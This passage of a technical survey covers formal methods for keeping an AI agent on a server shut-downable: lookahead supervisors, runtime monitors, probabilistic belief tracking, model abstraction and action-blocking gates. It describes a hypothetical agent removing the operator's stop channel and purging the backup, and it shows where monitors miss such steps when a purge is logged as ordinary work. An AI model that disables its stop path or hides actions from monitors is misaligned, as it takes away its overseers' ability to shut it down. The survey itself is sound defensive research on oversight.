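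The state s2 shows the difference. The original conservative supervisor treats every branch of full length N as pending, even one that has just completed its task. It therefore needs N = 3 to accept "restore, stop", although the stop comes after two steps. If the operator and the agent cooperate, so that no event is uncontrollable, the supervisor of Kumar and colleagues needs only N = 2. (The simple monitor above also needs only two steps, because it knows that nothing follows off.)

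Kumar and colleagues prove that their supervisor is never more restrictive than the conservative one with the same number of lookahead steps, N. If the requirement includes completing a task, their supervisor is also never more permissive than the conservative one with N + 1 steps. For these requirements, which include keeping stopping possible, it therefore gains at most what one extra step of lookahead would give the conservative supervisor. If the rules only forbid certain events or states, either their supervisor with N steps or the conservative one with N + 1 can be more permissive, depending on the system.

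### Searching ahead from the live state

Yabandeh, Knezevic and colleagues, in *CrystalBall*, applied lookahead to running software in 2009. Their system is for distributed programs, in which many machines, called nodes, exchange messages. Each node runs a model checker next to the program and uses the program's own code as the model:

1. The node collects copies of its neighbours' states, taken so that together they form a consistent picture.
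2. The model checker searches from this picture for sequences of events that break a stated safety property. To save time, it skips most orderings of events that do not affect each other.
3. If it finds a violation, the node considers temporarily refusing the message that would lead to it. It does so only if a further search finds no problem with the refusal.
4. As a fallback, the node tries out each action on a copy of its state immediately before taking it.

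Yabandeh and colleagues tested this on a program that arranges nodes in a tree, with 25 nodes and about one leaving and rejoining every minute. The program entered 121 inconsistent states in 1.4 hours without CrystalBall, and none with it. Over 14,956 actions, the search predicted a violation 480 times and changed the program's behaviour in 415 of these cases. The fallback intervened 160 times. Nodes took no longer to join the tree than before.

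The second test used Paxos, a protocol by which machines agree on a value, with two inserted bugs and 100 runs for each. The search prevented 74% of the violations for the first bug and 89% for the second, and the fallback prevented another 25% and 7%. The remaining 1% and 4% were missed because a node lacked some of the other nodes' states.

Starting from the live state made the search practical. An exhaustive search from the initial state ran for 17 hours without finding any of the bugs that CrystalBall found. With 100 nodes, it got only one or two steps deep. CrystalBall's searches typically went seven or eight steps deep. Their memory use grew exponentially with depth but stayed below one megabyte. Yabandeh and colleagues prefer to act on early predictions because a later intervention may come after a point of no return.

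CrystalBall searches for a visibly bad state, and one branch that reaches such a state is enough. To conclude that stopping is no longer possible from s3, the program would have to start a second search there, explore everything that can follow, and find no way to off. This is easy on the example server, but on a large system, finding no stop within eight steps would justify only the conservative monitor's alarm. Skipping event orderings adds to the uncertainty, because the skipped part of the tree may contain a way to stop.

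More recent designs take their predictions from the controller. Some self-driving vehicles, for example, generate many possible trajectories before they choose their next action. Ulus (2026), in *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future*, describes a monitor that checks each of these predicted continuations against rules with two parts. The first part concerns the past and determines whether the rule applies now. The second states what the predicted continuation must do. A rule for the server might be:

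- Past: the agent has removed the channel and has not restored it since.
- Future: the agent restores the channel before any purge.

After "edit, remove", the rule allows the continuation "work, restore" and rules out "work, purge". The controller then chooses among the allowed continuations. Ulus uses the same fast monitoring software for the past and future parts by reversing the future rule and reading each prediction backwards. The monitor for the past takes tens to hundreds of nanoseconds per observation. The predictions need the most computation, because a vehicle may generate thousands of them, each with hundreds of states and reaching up to 30 seconds ahead.

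Each rule judges one continuation at a time, so it remains a linear-time requirement. A set of predictions can still show that stopping is possible, because one correct prediction that ends with the system off is enough. To show that stopping is impossible, the set would have to cover every continuation, and controllers generate only some of them.

### Dividing a requirement between model checker and monitor

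A team can also check part of a requirement on a model before deployment and leave the rest to a monitor. Della Monica and Francalanza, in *Pushing runtime verification to the limit*, do this by splitting the formula. With the server's events in place of theirs, one of their examples becomes

⟨edit⟩(⟨undo⟩tt ∨ [purge]ff)

which requires that some edit leads to a state where the agent can undo it or cannot purge. No single trace can show that purge is unavailable, so the formula as a whole has no complete monitor. But it is equivalent to

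⟨edit⟩⟨undo⟩tt ∨ ⟨edit⟩[purge]ff

A monitor can confirm the left half if "edit, undo" occurs, and a model checker can examine the right half. The team can start with either check, running the monitor for a trial period, and skip the other if the first confirms its half.

Della Monica and Francalanza want to leave as much of the checking as possible to the monitor. For a split with "or", this means finding the weakest formula that a monitor can confirm and that still guarantees the whole requirement. They find it by translating formulas into graphs that can be compared and simplified. Their solution covers only formulas without recursion, so it does not apply to AG EF off.

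An extension to recursion would not help with this requirement, because the model checker would still have to check the whole requirement. By the earlier argument about adding a step into a trap, the only formula that a monitor can confirm from events and that guarantees AG EF off is one that no system satisfies. If the requirement is split with "and", the only part that a monitor could refute is one that every system satisfies.

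A division along the nesting of the formula is more useful, provided the monitor sees states. Ferrando and Malvone (2022), in *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems*, use one for strategic properties, the kind that ATL expresses, such as the operator reading AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ F off. Their method applied to the server works as follows:

1. A model checker finds the states where the inner part, ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ F off, is true. These are off, s0 and s1.
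2. The program gives these states a new label, say "held", and replaces the inner part by it.
3. The outer part becomes the linear-time requirement G held, which a monitor checks on the running server.

The monitor rejects as soon as the agent removes the channel. For this small server, the model checker alone could have determined whether the whole requirement holds. The monitor adds only the moment when this execution lost the property.

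Ferrando and Malvone developed the method for models in which participants see only part of the state but remember what they have seen. No algorithm can decide in all cases whether such a model satisfies a strategic property in ATL. If every participant can see the full state, the time needed to check such a property grows only polynomially with the size of the model. The method therefore looks for parts of the model in which everyone can tell all states apart, and replaces the rest with a single state. Every label in that state is false in a pessimistic version of the model and true in an optimistic version. A group can achieve a goal in the full model if it can do so in the pessimistic version, and cannot if it is unable to do so even in the optimistic version.

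When the model checker cannot settle part of a formula, the method drops the strategic operators from that part and monitors the remaining linear-time formula. The monitor's verdicts therefore prove less than the original formula states. For example, if the server stops after "edit, remove, restore", the monitor accepts F off. By Ferrando and Malvone's first lemma on monitoring, this proves that all participants together can reach off (the cooperative reading), but not that the operator could have done so alone.

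A rejection proves only that the goal can fail when nobody is trying to achieve it. In their main theorem, Ferrando and Malvone claim that a rejection proves that even all participants working together cannot achieve the goal, but this does not follow. For example, if the goal is that the channel always stays in place, an execution in which the agent removes it leads to a rejection, even though the agent could have left it alone.

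In tests on 10,000 random models for each level of visibility, the method reached a verdict in more than 80% of cases. Ferrando and Malvone had no collection of realistic models to test it on, and they caution that results on such models may differ.

### Earlier verdicts on linear-time requirements

A model also helps a monitor whose requirement concerns only the present execution. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, use the model as an assumption that excludes some continuations. After each observation, their monitor considers every execution of the model that fits the observations so far and gives one of four verdicts:

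- Satisfied, if all these executions meet the requirement.
- Violated, if all of them break it.
- Unknown, if some meet it and others break it.
- Out of model, if no execution of the model fits the observations.

A monitor without a model can never reject F off. A monitor with the table rejects it after "edit, remove, purge", because from then on the system can only keep working forever.

The assumption can be much simpler than a full model. Cimatti and colleagues give the example of assuming that an event p occurs at most once. If the requirement is that p never occurs, the monitor reports a violation when p occurs. After dealing with the problem, an operator can reset the monitor so that it evaluates the requirement from that point on, while still taking past events into account. It now reports that the requirement is satisfied, because p cannot occur again under the assumption. If p does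 occur again, the monitor reports that the system's behaviour no longer fits the model. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to requirements with deadlines.

These verdicts depend on what all remaining executions have in common, whereas EF off holds if at least one of them reaches off. For F off, the monitor reports a violation exactly when no remaining execution reaches off, which is when the server has left the recoverable set on the cooperative reading. "Unknown" then means that the server can still stop but need not. This correspondence does not hold for AG EF off, which no linear-time requirement expresses, or for the operator reading. After "edit, remove", the verdict on F off is still unknown because the agent may restore the channel, but the operator alone can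 no longer stop the server.

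## When the state is hidden or the model is wrong

A monitor can use the server's table to detect when stopping has become impossible, but only if it can identify the server's current state and the table is correct. Real logs often leave out the event that matters. For example, if the agent deletes the old settings through a general clean-up script, the log may record the purge as ordinary work. A table can also be wrong from the start, or become wrong when a software update breaks the restore command.

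### Tracking the possible states

Suppose the log records a purge as work. After "edit, remove" the server must be in s2, but after one more work event it may be in s2 or s3. A monitor can keep the set of states that fit the log. At each new event, it replaces them with every state they can reach by a step that is logged as that event. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, show that each update takes time proportional to the number of steps in the model. If the log later shows a restore, the set shrinks to s0 alone, because s3 has no restore step.

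On the cooperative reading, stopping is certainly still possible if every state in the set is recoverable, and certainly impossible if none is. The set {s2, s3} meets neither condition, so the monitor's answer is inconclusive. Further work events don't change the set, so the answer stays inconclusive however many follow.

A monitor can use probabilities to distinguish these cases. Suppose each step in s2 has probability 0.02 of being a purge, and nobody restores the channel. The server is still in s2 after n steps with probability 0.98ⁿ, so the chance that stopping has become impossible is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. This is 4% after two steps, 6% after three and 64% after fifty. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 5% raises the alarm at the third step.

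A probability distribution over the states the system may be in is known as a belief. In this example the log adds nothing to the belief except the number of steps, because s2 and s3 both produce nothing but work. Now suppose that in s2 the agent restores the channel with probability 0.1, purges with probability 0.02 and otherwise works. Each work event now counts as evidence for s3, since an agent in s2 might have restored the channel instead. The monitor updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

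1. For each possible step, multiply the probability of the state it starts from by the probability of the step.
2. Keep only the steps that the log would record as the observed event, and add up the results for each state they lead to.
3. Divide by the total, so that the probabilities again sum to 1.

After the first work event, step 2 gives 0.88 for s2 and 0.02 for s3, so the probability of s3 is 0.02/0.90, or 2.2%. This rises to 7.2% after three work events and 99% after fifty. A long log of only work events is more alarming here than in the first example, although this agent is more helpful.

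Both calculations assume that every event reaches the monitor. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) covers channels that lose, repeat, reorder or corrupt events, but only for linear-time requirements.

### When the agent's choices have no probabilities

The figure of 0.02 treats the agent as a random device, but often the probabilities are known for only part of a system's behaviour. In s2, for example, the agent might tidy up, which purges the backup with probability 0.02, or leave the files alone, which never purges it. If the log records both as work and nobody knows how often the agent will tidy up, the suitable model is a Markov decision process, which combines free choices with random outcomes.

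Junges and colleagues define the risk of a trace for such models. Each state s has a risk r(s), such as the probability of a crash within the next ten steps. A scheduler σ is a rule that makes all the free choices. The risk of a trace τ is

R(τ) = max over σ of Σ_π Pr_σ(π | τ) · r(last state of π)

where the sum runs over all paths π of the same length as the trace. For each scheduler, the formula gives the average risk of the present state, given what the monitor has seen. The maximum then assumes the worst scheduler. On the server, let r be 1 in s3 and 0 in every other state. The worst scheduler tidies up at every step, so the risk is again 4% after two steps and 6% after three. On the operator reading r is also 1 in s2, and the risk reaches 1 as soon as the agent removes the channel.

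Exact tracking can require a great deal of computation in these models. If all steps have known probabilities, the monitor needs only one belief. If some steps are free choices, each combination of choices can lead to a different belief. The monitor can discard any mixture of beliefs, because a mixture is never riskier than the riskiest belief in it. Junges and colleagues prove that too many beliefs may still remain. In their example, a system enters one of n components at random, and in each component an unseen choice decides between a high state and a low state. The model has 2n + 1 states, but the monitor has to keep 2ⁿ beliefs, one for each combination of choices, which is about a billion beliefs for a model with 61 states.

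A monitor cannot safely drop beliefs that look harmless, because in some models any of them can later become the riskiest. Rounding small probabilities down to zero is also unsafe, and the error has no upper bound. Suppose the server's monitor rounds every probability below 3% to zero. After the first work event it computes a 2% chance of s3, rounds this to zero, and does the same after every later event. It never reports any risk, although the true chance climbs to 64% by the fiftieth step.

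Junges and colleagues avoid keeping beliefs altogether. After each observation, their alternative algorithm builds a larger model from the whole trace:

1. Copy the original model once for each observation in the trace, so that each step leads from one copy to the next.
2. From each state s in the last copy, add a step that leads to a goal with probability r(s) and to a dead end otherwise. (This requires scaling the risks to lie between 0 and 1.)
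3. Send every path that disagrees with the trace back to the start.
4. Compute the highest probability with which any scheduler can reach the goal.

This probability is the scaled risk of the trace. Sending paths back has the same effect as simulating the system repeatedly and discarding every run whose log differs from the real one. The computation takes polynomial time, whereas tracking beliefs can take exponential time. But the enlarged model grows with the length of the trace, which matters for a server that runs for months.

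The experiments used models of a plane landing while a vehicle may cross the runway, a robot with a draining battery, and a robot avoiding another robot. Junges and colleagues simulated 50 traces for each model and allowed one second per observation. For five of the eight models, the table shows how many traces each method followed for 500 observations without exceeding that limit. The last two columns use the same enlarged model with different solvers.

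| Model | States | Tracking beliefs | Enlarged model, exact solver | Enlarged model, iterative solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane, simple sensor | 20,910 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Plane, two-state sensor | 41,820 | 0 | 11 | 50 |
| Battery, two-state sensor | 90,145 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| Other robot always visible | 377,101 | 50 | 45 | 43 |
| Other robot visible only nearby | 2,161 | 1 | 49 | 35 |

The number of states in a model is a poor guide to how hard it is to monitor. Tracking beliefs worked for the largest model but failed for the smallest, where the other robot is often out of sight, so many states fit the same trace. A team could run both methods in parallel and use whichever result comes first.

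### Learning the probabilities from data

The model still needs probabilities like 0.02. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, learn them from simulated runs in which the state is visible. They give each step an interval instead of a single probability. The monitor then computes the highest risk that a trace could have under probabilities within those intervals, which also takes only polynomial time.

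Every interval starts almost as wide as possible, for example from 1% to 99%. Suppose the simulation visits a state N times and takes a certain step k times. As long as the observed frequencies agree with the current intervals, the learner replaces each bound b of that step's interval by

(n · b + k) / (n + N)

where n is the weight of the earlier data. If n = 10 and the agent purges twice in 100 steps from s2, the interval for purge becomes 1.9% to 10.8%. With 200 purges in 10,000 steps, it would be 2.0% to 2.1%. If new data disagree with the intervals, the learner uses a smaller weight n, so that the new data count for more.

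With an alarm threshold of 5%, the monitor with data from only 100 steps raises the alarm after the first work event in s2, because the purge probability could be as high as 10.8%. With data from 10,000 steps, it raises the alarm only after the third work event, as it would with the exact probability.

Skurka and colleagues compare their monitors with an ideal monitor, which uses the true probabilities to compute the expected risk given the trace. Even the ideal monitor can be wrong about a particular run because it cannot observe the state. They call a monitor cautious if it never reports a lower risk than the ideal monitor does for the same trace, and they prove that a monitor is cautious if the true probabilities lie within its intervals. The intervals converge to the true probabilities as the number of samples grows, but with any finite number of samples, the true probabilities may lie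 outside them.

Rarely visited states keep wide intervals for a long time. The learner therefore finds the traces whose lowest and highest possible risks are still far apart, and runs new simulations from the states those traces lead to. On one model, this produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two thirds as many states.

Skurka and colleagues tested the monitors on models with 101 to 21,520 states, most of them adapted from the plane and robot examples. They measured how often each monitor failed to warn of an unsafe run. The interval monitors missed fewer unsafe runs than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold, except on the largest models and on a version of snakes and ladders with some state variables removed. On one robot model, monitors with single learned probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half the traces, while the interval monitors almost always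 overestimated it. Two monitors trained without a model, one using regression and one a neural network, were much less accurate.

On the robot model with 2,161 states, the more cautious interval monitor took 20 milliseconds per risk estimate, compared with 1.8 for a monitor using single probabilities. The method also worked poorly on larger models. On a plane model with 10,760 states, no method came close to the ideal monitor, and learning the full model with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours.

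These models contain no free choices, so the learned probabilities have to include the agent's behavior. If the agent behaves differently in the simulation than on the real server, the intervals will be wrong. The method also needs a complete list of states and steps before learning starts. If purge is missing from the list, it gets no interval.

### Two ways for a model to hide a trap

A model of the server without purge satisfies AG EF off, although the real server violates it. Including every step that nobody can rule out would restore purge, but it could also add steps that the real server cannot take, and those can hide a violation too.

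Suppose a team merges s2 and s3 into one state, "channel missing", to make the model smaller. The merged state keeps the steps of both, so work and purge lead back to it and restore leads to s0. This model contains every execution of the real server, but it satisfies AG EF off because it wrongly allows restore after a purge.

Piribauer and Zschuppe (2026), in *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement*, study how the truth of such requirements changes when merged states are split again. If every execution of a merged model meets a linear-time requirement, so does every execution of the original. The same holds for branching-time requirements that use only "on every future", but not for those that use "on some future". Their example is a counter that goes up or down by 1 at each step. In a coarse merged model it can be at 0 after exactly three steps, but in a finer one it cannot.

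Checking AG EF off therefore needs two kinds of approximation at once. The model must include every step the system might take, so that no reachable state is missed, but the paths to off that the check relies on must use only steps the system is sure to be able to take.

### May-steps and must-steps

A modal transition system records which steps the real system might have, called may-steps, and which it certainly has, called must-steps. Every must-step is also a may-step, and any step that is not a may-step is impossible. *Labelled transition systems as a Stone space* credits this formalism to Larsen and Thomsen.

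According to *Abstract Model Repair* (2015), must-steps prove existential requirements and may-steps prove universal ones, while the roles are reversed for refuting them. For AG EF off, this gives three possible answers:

- The requirement holds if must-steps lead to off from every state that may-steps can reach.
- It fails if must-steps can reach a state from which not even may-steps lead to off.
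- Otherwise the model does not settle the question.

In the merged model, restore is only a may-step, because it exists in s2 but not in s3. The only must-step from "channel missing" is work. No path of must-steps leads from there to off, but a path of may-steps does, so the answer is unknown. The team has to split the merged state again to find the violation.

The same method deals with a restore command that may no longer work. In the server without purge, the requirement holds if restore is a must-step. But a software update may have changed the format of the settings file so that the old backup no longer loads. The channel is then lost for good once the agent removes it, even though the model still contains a way back. A team that is unsure whether restore works should make it a may-step, which changes the answer from "holds" to "unknown".

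A monitor can use the same distinction to judge the current state. Computing backward from off along must-steps alone finds the states from which stopping is certainly possible, and following all may-steps finds those from which it might be possible. With restore as a may-step, stopping is certainly possible from off, s0 and s1, but only might be possible from s2. If the state is also hidden, the monitor can report stopping as possible only if it is certainly possible from every state that fits the log.

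On the operator reading, a strategy can rely only on the operator's must-steps and has to succeed against all the agent's may-steps. For example, if nobody has ruled out a step that lets the agent block the stop command in s1, then s1 is no longer certain, even though stop itself works there. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) extends this kind of reasoning to what groups of participants can achieve. Under its rule, "p holds after every next step" is true if p is true after every may-step, false if p is false after some must-step, and unknown otherwise.

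### Finding lost ways back in software

In *Input-Based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement*, Onderka and Ratschan (2024) check software against requirements of the form AG EF, which they call recovery properties. Their first example is an eight-state controller that moves an aircraft's landing gear according to the position of a lever. The controller has a fault that never appears in normal flight. If the power fails in flight while the gear is up, the controller restarts in its first state with the lever still set to "up". It then reaches a state in which it doesn't respond to the lever, and the crew can't lower the gear without switching the controller off and on again.

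The standard way to check large programs is to merge states and then split them wherever the merged model is too coarse. The most common version of this method does not support recovery properties, because it relies on the merged model having every possible execution, which is not a reliable basis for claims about "some future". Models with may-steps and must-steps do support them, but splitting can destroy must-steps. While all eight states form one merged state, that state has a must-step back to itself. If it is split into "gear down" and "gear up", one gear-down state can only move to a gear-up state, and others can stay down, so "gear down" has no must-step to either half. The finer model can no longer be used to prove even that the controller has a next step.

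Earlier researchers repaired this with more complicated must-steps, which lead to at least one of several states. Onderka and Ratschan split inputs instead. Their method computes what follows from the first state with the inputs left unknown. If the answer is still unknown, it picks an input, tries each of its values separately, and computes again. Each step in the resulting model is both a may-step and a must-step, and only the contents of the states remain uncertain. For the landing gear, splitting one input was enough to find the fault.

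They also found a fault in one of their own programs, which they had already used in a physical device. The program calibrates an oscillator by setting the bits of an 8-bit output one after another. They expected that it could always return to the start of its main loop with an output of zero. In less than 20 seconds, their tool showed that it could not, because the program never wrote its final correction to the lowest bit. The only visible effect was a slight loss of precision, which ordinary testing would probably have missed. The check took under a minute on a version with more than 2⁸⁰ reachable states.

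This result concerns the compiled program together with a model of the chip, which Onderka and Ratschan wrote from its datasheet and instruction manual. It does not establish that a particular chip behaves as its datasheet describes.

### Checking the model while the system runs

A safety proof covers a real system only to the extent that the model describes it adequately (Platzer, *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2019). Nobody can know in advance everything a physical system might do, but a monitor can check whether its steps so far fit the model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive such a monitor from a model already proved safe.

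Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. The tank holds at most m litres and now contains x litres. A controller sets the flow f, between −1 and 1 litre per second, and runs again after at most ε seconds. To be safe until then, it may choose a flow of at most (m − x)/ε. If f⁺ and x⁺ are the flow and the water level at the next measurement, t⁺ seconds later, the monitor checks that

- −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε
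- x⁺ = x + f⁺ · t⁺
- x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0
- 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

A 10-litre tank, for example, contains 9 litres, and ε = 2. The controller may choose a flow of at most 0.5 litres per second. If it chooses 0.5, the level should be 9.5 litres one second later. A reading of 9.7 does not fit the model, perhaps because a valve is stuck, so the monitor raises the alarm even though the tank has not overflowed. A monitor that watched only for an overflow would react too late. In practice, the monitor allows some tolerance because sensors are inexact.

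A theorem prover derives the conditions from the model automatically. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the system is still safe if it started in a permitted state and every pair of successive measurements has passed the check. When a check fails, the proof no longer applies and a fallback controller takes over. They extended the method to systems with partly hidden states in *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018).

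The same idea works for the server. A monitor follows the log through the table and raises an alarm at any event the table does not allow. If the log shows a purge in s1, the table is missing a may-step, and one trace is enough to prove it. Cimatti and colleagues' verdict "out of model" is the result of this kind of check. After an alarm, the operator has reason to stop the server while stop still works, because the table no longer shows what the agent might do next. A log without such events does not prove the table is complete, since the next event may be one the table lacks.

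### Steps that nobody tries

Mitsch and Platzer define a system as fitting a model if it reaches only states that the model reaches. A controller that always chooses half the permitted inflow fits the model of the tank. This definition is right for safety, because a system that does less than a safe model is also safe. But it covers only the may-steps, so a system can fit the model while lacking steps that people rely on to stop it.

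Suppose the team's model is the server without purge, but the real server also lacks restore. The model satisfies AG EF off and the real server does not, yet the monitor never sees a step outside the model. The original limit now applies to checking the model. If nobody tries to restore the channel, the log is the same whether or not restore works, so a sound monitor can neither confirm nor refute the must-step. A certificate learned from an agent's logs has the same gap.

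If the agent tries to restore the channel and the log shows that the command failed, restore is not a must-step in that state. One success does not establish that it is a must-step, because a state of the model usually stands for many states of the real server. For example, "channel removed" covers both a server with an intact backup and one whose backup no longer loads, and a successful restore shows only that the command worked with the backup as it was then. To justify a must-step for the whole state, the team also needs a reason why the differences between these server states do not affect whether restore works.

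Doubt about a must-step can raise the estimated risk more than the hidden purges do. In the first example, nobody tries to restore the channel, and each step in s2 is a purge with probability 0.02. If the team also believes, independently of the purges, that restore is broken with probability 10%, the chance that stopping is impossible is 10% as soon as the agent removes the channel. This is above the alarm threshold of 5%. After three more steps the chance is 1 − 0.9 · 0.98³, or 15%, compared with 6% if restore is sure to work.

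The monitor can update its estimate about purges as the log grows, but not the 10% probability that restore is broken. Work events are equally likely whether or not restore is broken, so under Bayes' rule no number of them changes that probability. To lower it, the team has to test restore, for example by deliberately removing the channel, with someone ready to cut the power, and having the agent restore it.

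## Blocking actions before control is lost

A monitor reports that stopping may have become impossible only after the agent has removed the channel. A gate between the agent and the server receives each action the agent proposes and allows or blocks it before it takes effect. On the example server, a gate could let the agent work and edit permissions but block every purge.

A gate may not be able to enforce AG EF off. Like a monitor, it observes only one execution, and two theorems limit what any mechanism can enforce from that alone.

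### What a gate can enforce from one execution

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* studies mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt the program when it is about to break a policy. Firewalls and most protection mechanisms in operating systems work this way. Such a mechanism has to judge each execution by itself, because it has no information about the program's other possible executions. It cannot accept a bad beginning that later steps might make up for, since the program might end first. If it rejects an execution, it must do so after finitely many steps. Schneider shows that any policy that fits these limits is a safety property. One example is the rule that a program sends no messages after reading a file. To enforce it, the mechanism only has to record whether the program has read a file.

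Ruling out more executions therefore never makes a system violate a policy of this kind, but it can make AG EF off false, as it did when the server lost its restore step.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a related theorem for gates placed before irreversible actions, such as payments and emails. A gate must be sound, meaning that the actions it lets through never break the policy, whatever the agent proposes. It must also be transparent, meaning that it changes nothing as long as the agent's proposals comply. For a policy that allows at least one execution, such a gate exists if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can compute whether a finite sequence of actions is still acceptable.

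If the policy is a safety property, the gate can enforce it by blocking exactly those actions that would complete a bad prefix. If it is not, some infinite sequence x violates the policy even though every finite beginning of x can be extended to a compliant sequence. Suppose the agent proposes the actions of x one by one. At each step, the actions so far, including the proposed one, also begin some compliant sequence, so transparency requires the gate to allow the proposed action. The gate therefore allows all of x and is not sound.

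Ray's example is the policy that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The gate has to allow a payment, because the sequence "pay, confirm" complies, but if the confirmation never comes, the money has already gone. Some older models of enforcement solve this by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives, which works only for actions that can wait. The same problem arises on the server if the agent is required to eventually restore the channel after every removal. Allowing the removal means relying on the agent to restore the channel, while blocking it also obstructs agents that would have restored it.

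The requirement that the gate can compute what is acceptable matters once a policy involves quantities. On the server, the gate needs only the current state. Under a contract that reserves money for a shutdown, it must also add up what the agent has spent. Ray shows that such rules can become too complicated to check in advance. If the rules can use two counters that rise and fall, and can test whether a counter is zero, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the rules would ever block anything. An algorithm can do so if the counters only rise, the rules compare them only with fixed limits, and a few further restrictions hold. Spending caps meet these restrictions.

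### Turning AG EF off into a rule for a gate

Both theorems concern policies on single executions, and AG EF off is not such a policy. A model of the system resolves the apparent conflict by supplying knowledge of alternative executions. Schneider excluded mechanisms that have this knowledge, remarking that it would give them more power but leaving open how much. The server's table contains this knowledge, so a team can use it to compute the recoverable set before deployment. "Never leave the recoverable set" is then a requirement on a single sequence of states, and any violation can be detected at the step that leaves the set. The requirement is therefore a safety property, and a gate that knows the current state can enforce it.

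A gate also has an easier task than a monitor in one respect, because it changes the system instead of evaluating it as it is. Without a gate, the server violates AG EF off whatever happens at runtime, but it can satisfy this requirement once the gate is added.

The gate allows a step only if every state it could lead to is in the recoverable set. On the cooperative reading, only purge leaves the set, so the gate blocks it and "restore, stop" remains possible from s2. On the operator reading, s2 is already outside the set, so the gate blocks remove and the server never reaches s2.

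In the logic of actions used earlier, "purge never happens" is a formula of the fragment sHML, which can forbid actions but cannot express that an action is possible. In *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022), Aceto, Cassar and colleagues prove that monitors that only disable actions are enough to enforce this fragment. Their systems also receive inputs, which a monitor disables by closing the port they arrive through. This can leave the system waiting for an input that never comes, so the monitor may have to supply a default one. A gate on the server should not interfere with the operator's inputs, because the stop command is one of them.

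Now suppose the disk holding the old settings may fail while the channel is missing, which takes the server from s2 to s3. A gate can observe a disk failure but not prevent it. Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's analysis to deal with such uncontrollable events. The path "restore, stop" still leads from s2 to off, so a plain backward search counts s2 as recoverable. But recovery from s2 depends on whether the agent restores the channel before the disk fails. To keep the server out of s3, the gate has to keep it out of s2 by blocking remove on the cooperative reading as well.

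### When blocking removes the way back

Blocking an action can itself remove the path to the off state. Suppose the disk is reliable while idle, but the agent has to open the backup before it can restore the channel, and the disk may fail while the backup is open. The other states are unchanged.

| State | Situation | Possible steps |
|---|---|---|
| s2 | channel removed, backup closed | work → s2; open → s4; purge → s3 |
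| s4 | channel removed, backup open | restore → s0; fault → s3 |

Off is reachable from every state except s3. A gate designed only to keep the server out of s3 would block purge. It would also block open, because it can't prevent the fault in s4. But open was the only way back from s2, so with both steps blocked, the agent can only work in s2 and off is no longer reachable from there. The server therefore violates AG EF off even though it never enters s3.

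The team therefore has to recompute the set until it is stable:

1. Delete every state from which no path through the remaining states leads to off.
2. Delete every state that has an uncontrollable step into a deleted state.
3. Repeat both steps until neither deletes anything.

The first round deletes s3 and then s4. The second deletes s2, which can no longer reach off. Later rounds delete nothing, so off, s0 and s1 remain. The gate allows only steps that stay within these states, so it blocks remove.

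This computation and the lookahead supervisors of Chung and colleagues both come from supervisory control, a branch of control engineering that goes back to papers by Ramadge and Wonham in 1987. Engineers mark the states in which the plant, such as a group of robots and conveyors, has completed a task. They call the supervised plant nonblocking if it can always still reach a marked state. Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016), in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*, write this requirement as AG EF acc, where acc is true in the marked states. If off is the only marked state, this becomes AG EF off.

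In the notation for recursive formulas, let A be the set of all events and U the set of uncontrollable ones, and let off be true only in the off state. The stable set is then

max Z. min Y. ((off ∨ ⟨A⟩Y) ∧ [U]Z)

The inner part, min, collects the states that can reach off. The outer part, max, discards those from which an uncontrollable step could leave the set. Whenever the outer set shrinks, the inner computation has to start again, and each round may discard only one state. The worst-case running time that Ehlers and colleagues give therefore grows with the square of the number of states, whereas a plain backward search needs one pass.

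If this computation deletes the starting state, no gate can enforce the requirement. Otherwise, as Ehlers and colleagues show, there is a single most permissive supervisor, which blocks an event only when necessary. It exists because suitable sets of states can be combined. If every state in each of two sets can reach off without leaving its set, and no uncontrollable step leads out of either set, the same is true of their union, so there is a largest such set. Which events this supervisor blocks depends only on the current state, so the server's gate can be a short table of blocked steps.

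Ehlers and colleagues compare supervisors to parents, who can forbid things but cannot make them happen. If a gate blocked everything except restore in s2, the agent could still take no action. Blocking all the agent's actions in s2 is not a safe default either, because under the cooperative reading of AG EF off, it removes the only way to stop the server. For policies on executions, by contrast, Ray can treat a block as always safe, because an action that never happens breaks no safety rule.

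Reactive synthesis, a neighbouring field in computer science, constructs controllers from linear-time requirements, often of the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the controller guarantees the following". Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar (2019), in *On the relation between reactive synthesis and supervisory control of non-terminating processes*, note that a controller can satisfy such a requirement by making the assumption false. For example, a controller that must obey stop commands as long as the channel works could cut the channel. Supervisory control rules this out by requiring that the plant and the supervisor can always both still meet their goals. Schmuck and colleagues show that this extra requirement is not ω-regular, so linear temporal logic cannot express it. For systems that never terminate, their algorithm for supervisory control nests four recursive computations, compared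 with three for reactive synthesis.

### Ways to off that nobody should rely on

If the model of the server includes a power failure that can happen in any state and leaves the server off for good, off is reachable even from s3. AG EF off therefore holds without any gate, so the most permissive supervisor lets the agent purge the backup. Lamport's example of a meteorite that gets money out of a cash machine raises the same problem.

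Ware and Malik criticise the nonblocking requirement in *Supervisory Control with Progressive Events*. In one of their examples, a supervisor controls a computer player in a board game and must ensure that the game can always end in a win or a draw for the computer. If the players can also reset the game, the supervisor may let the computer play into a position where defeat is certain, because a possible win or draw after a reset still satisfies the requirement.

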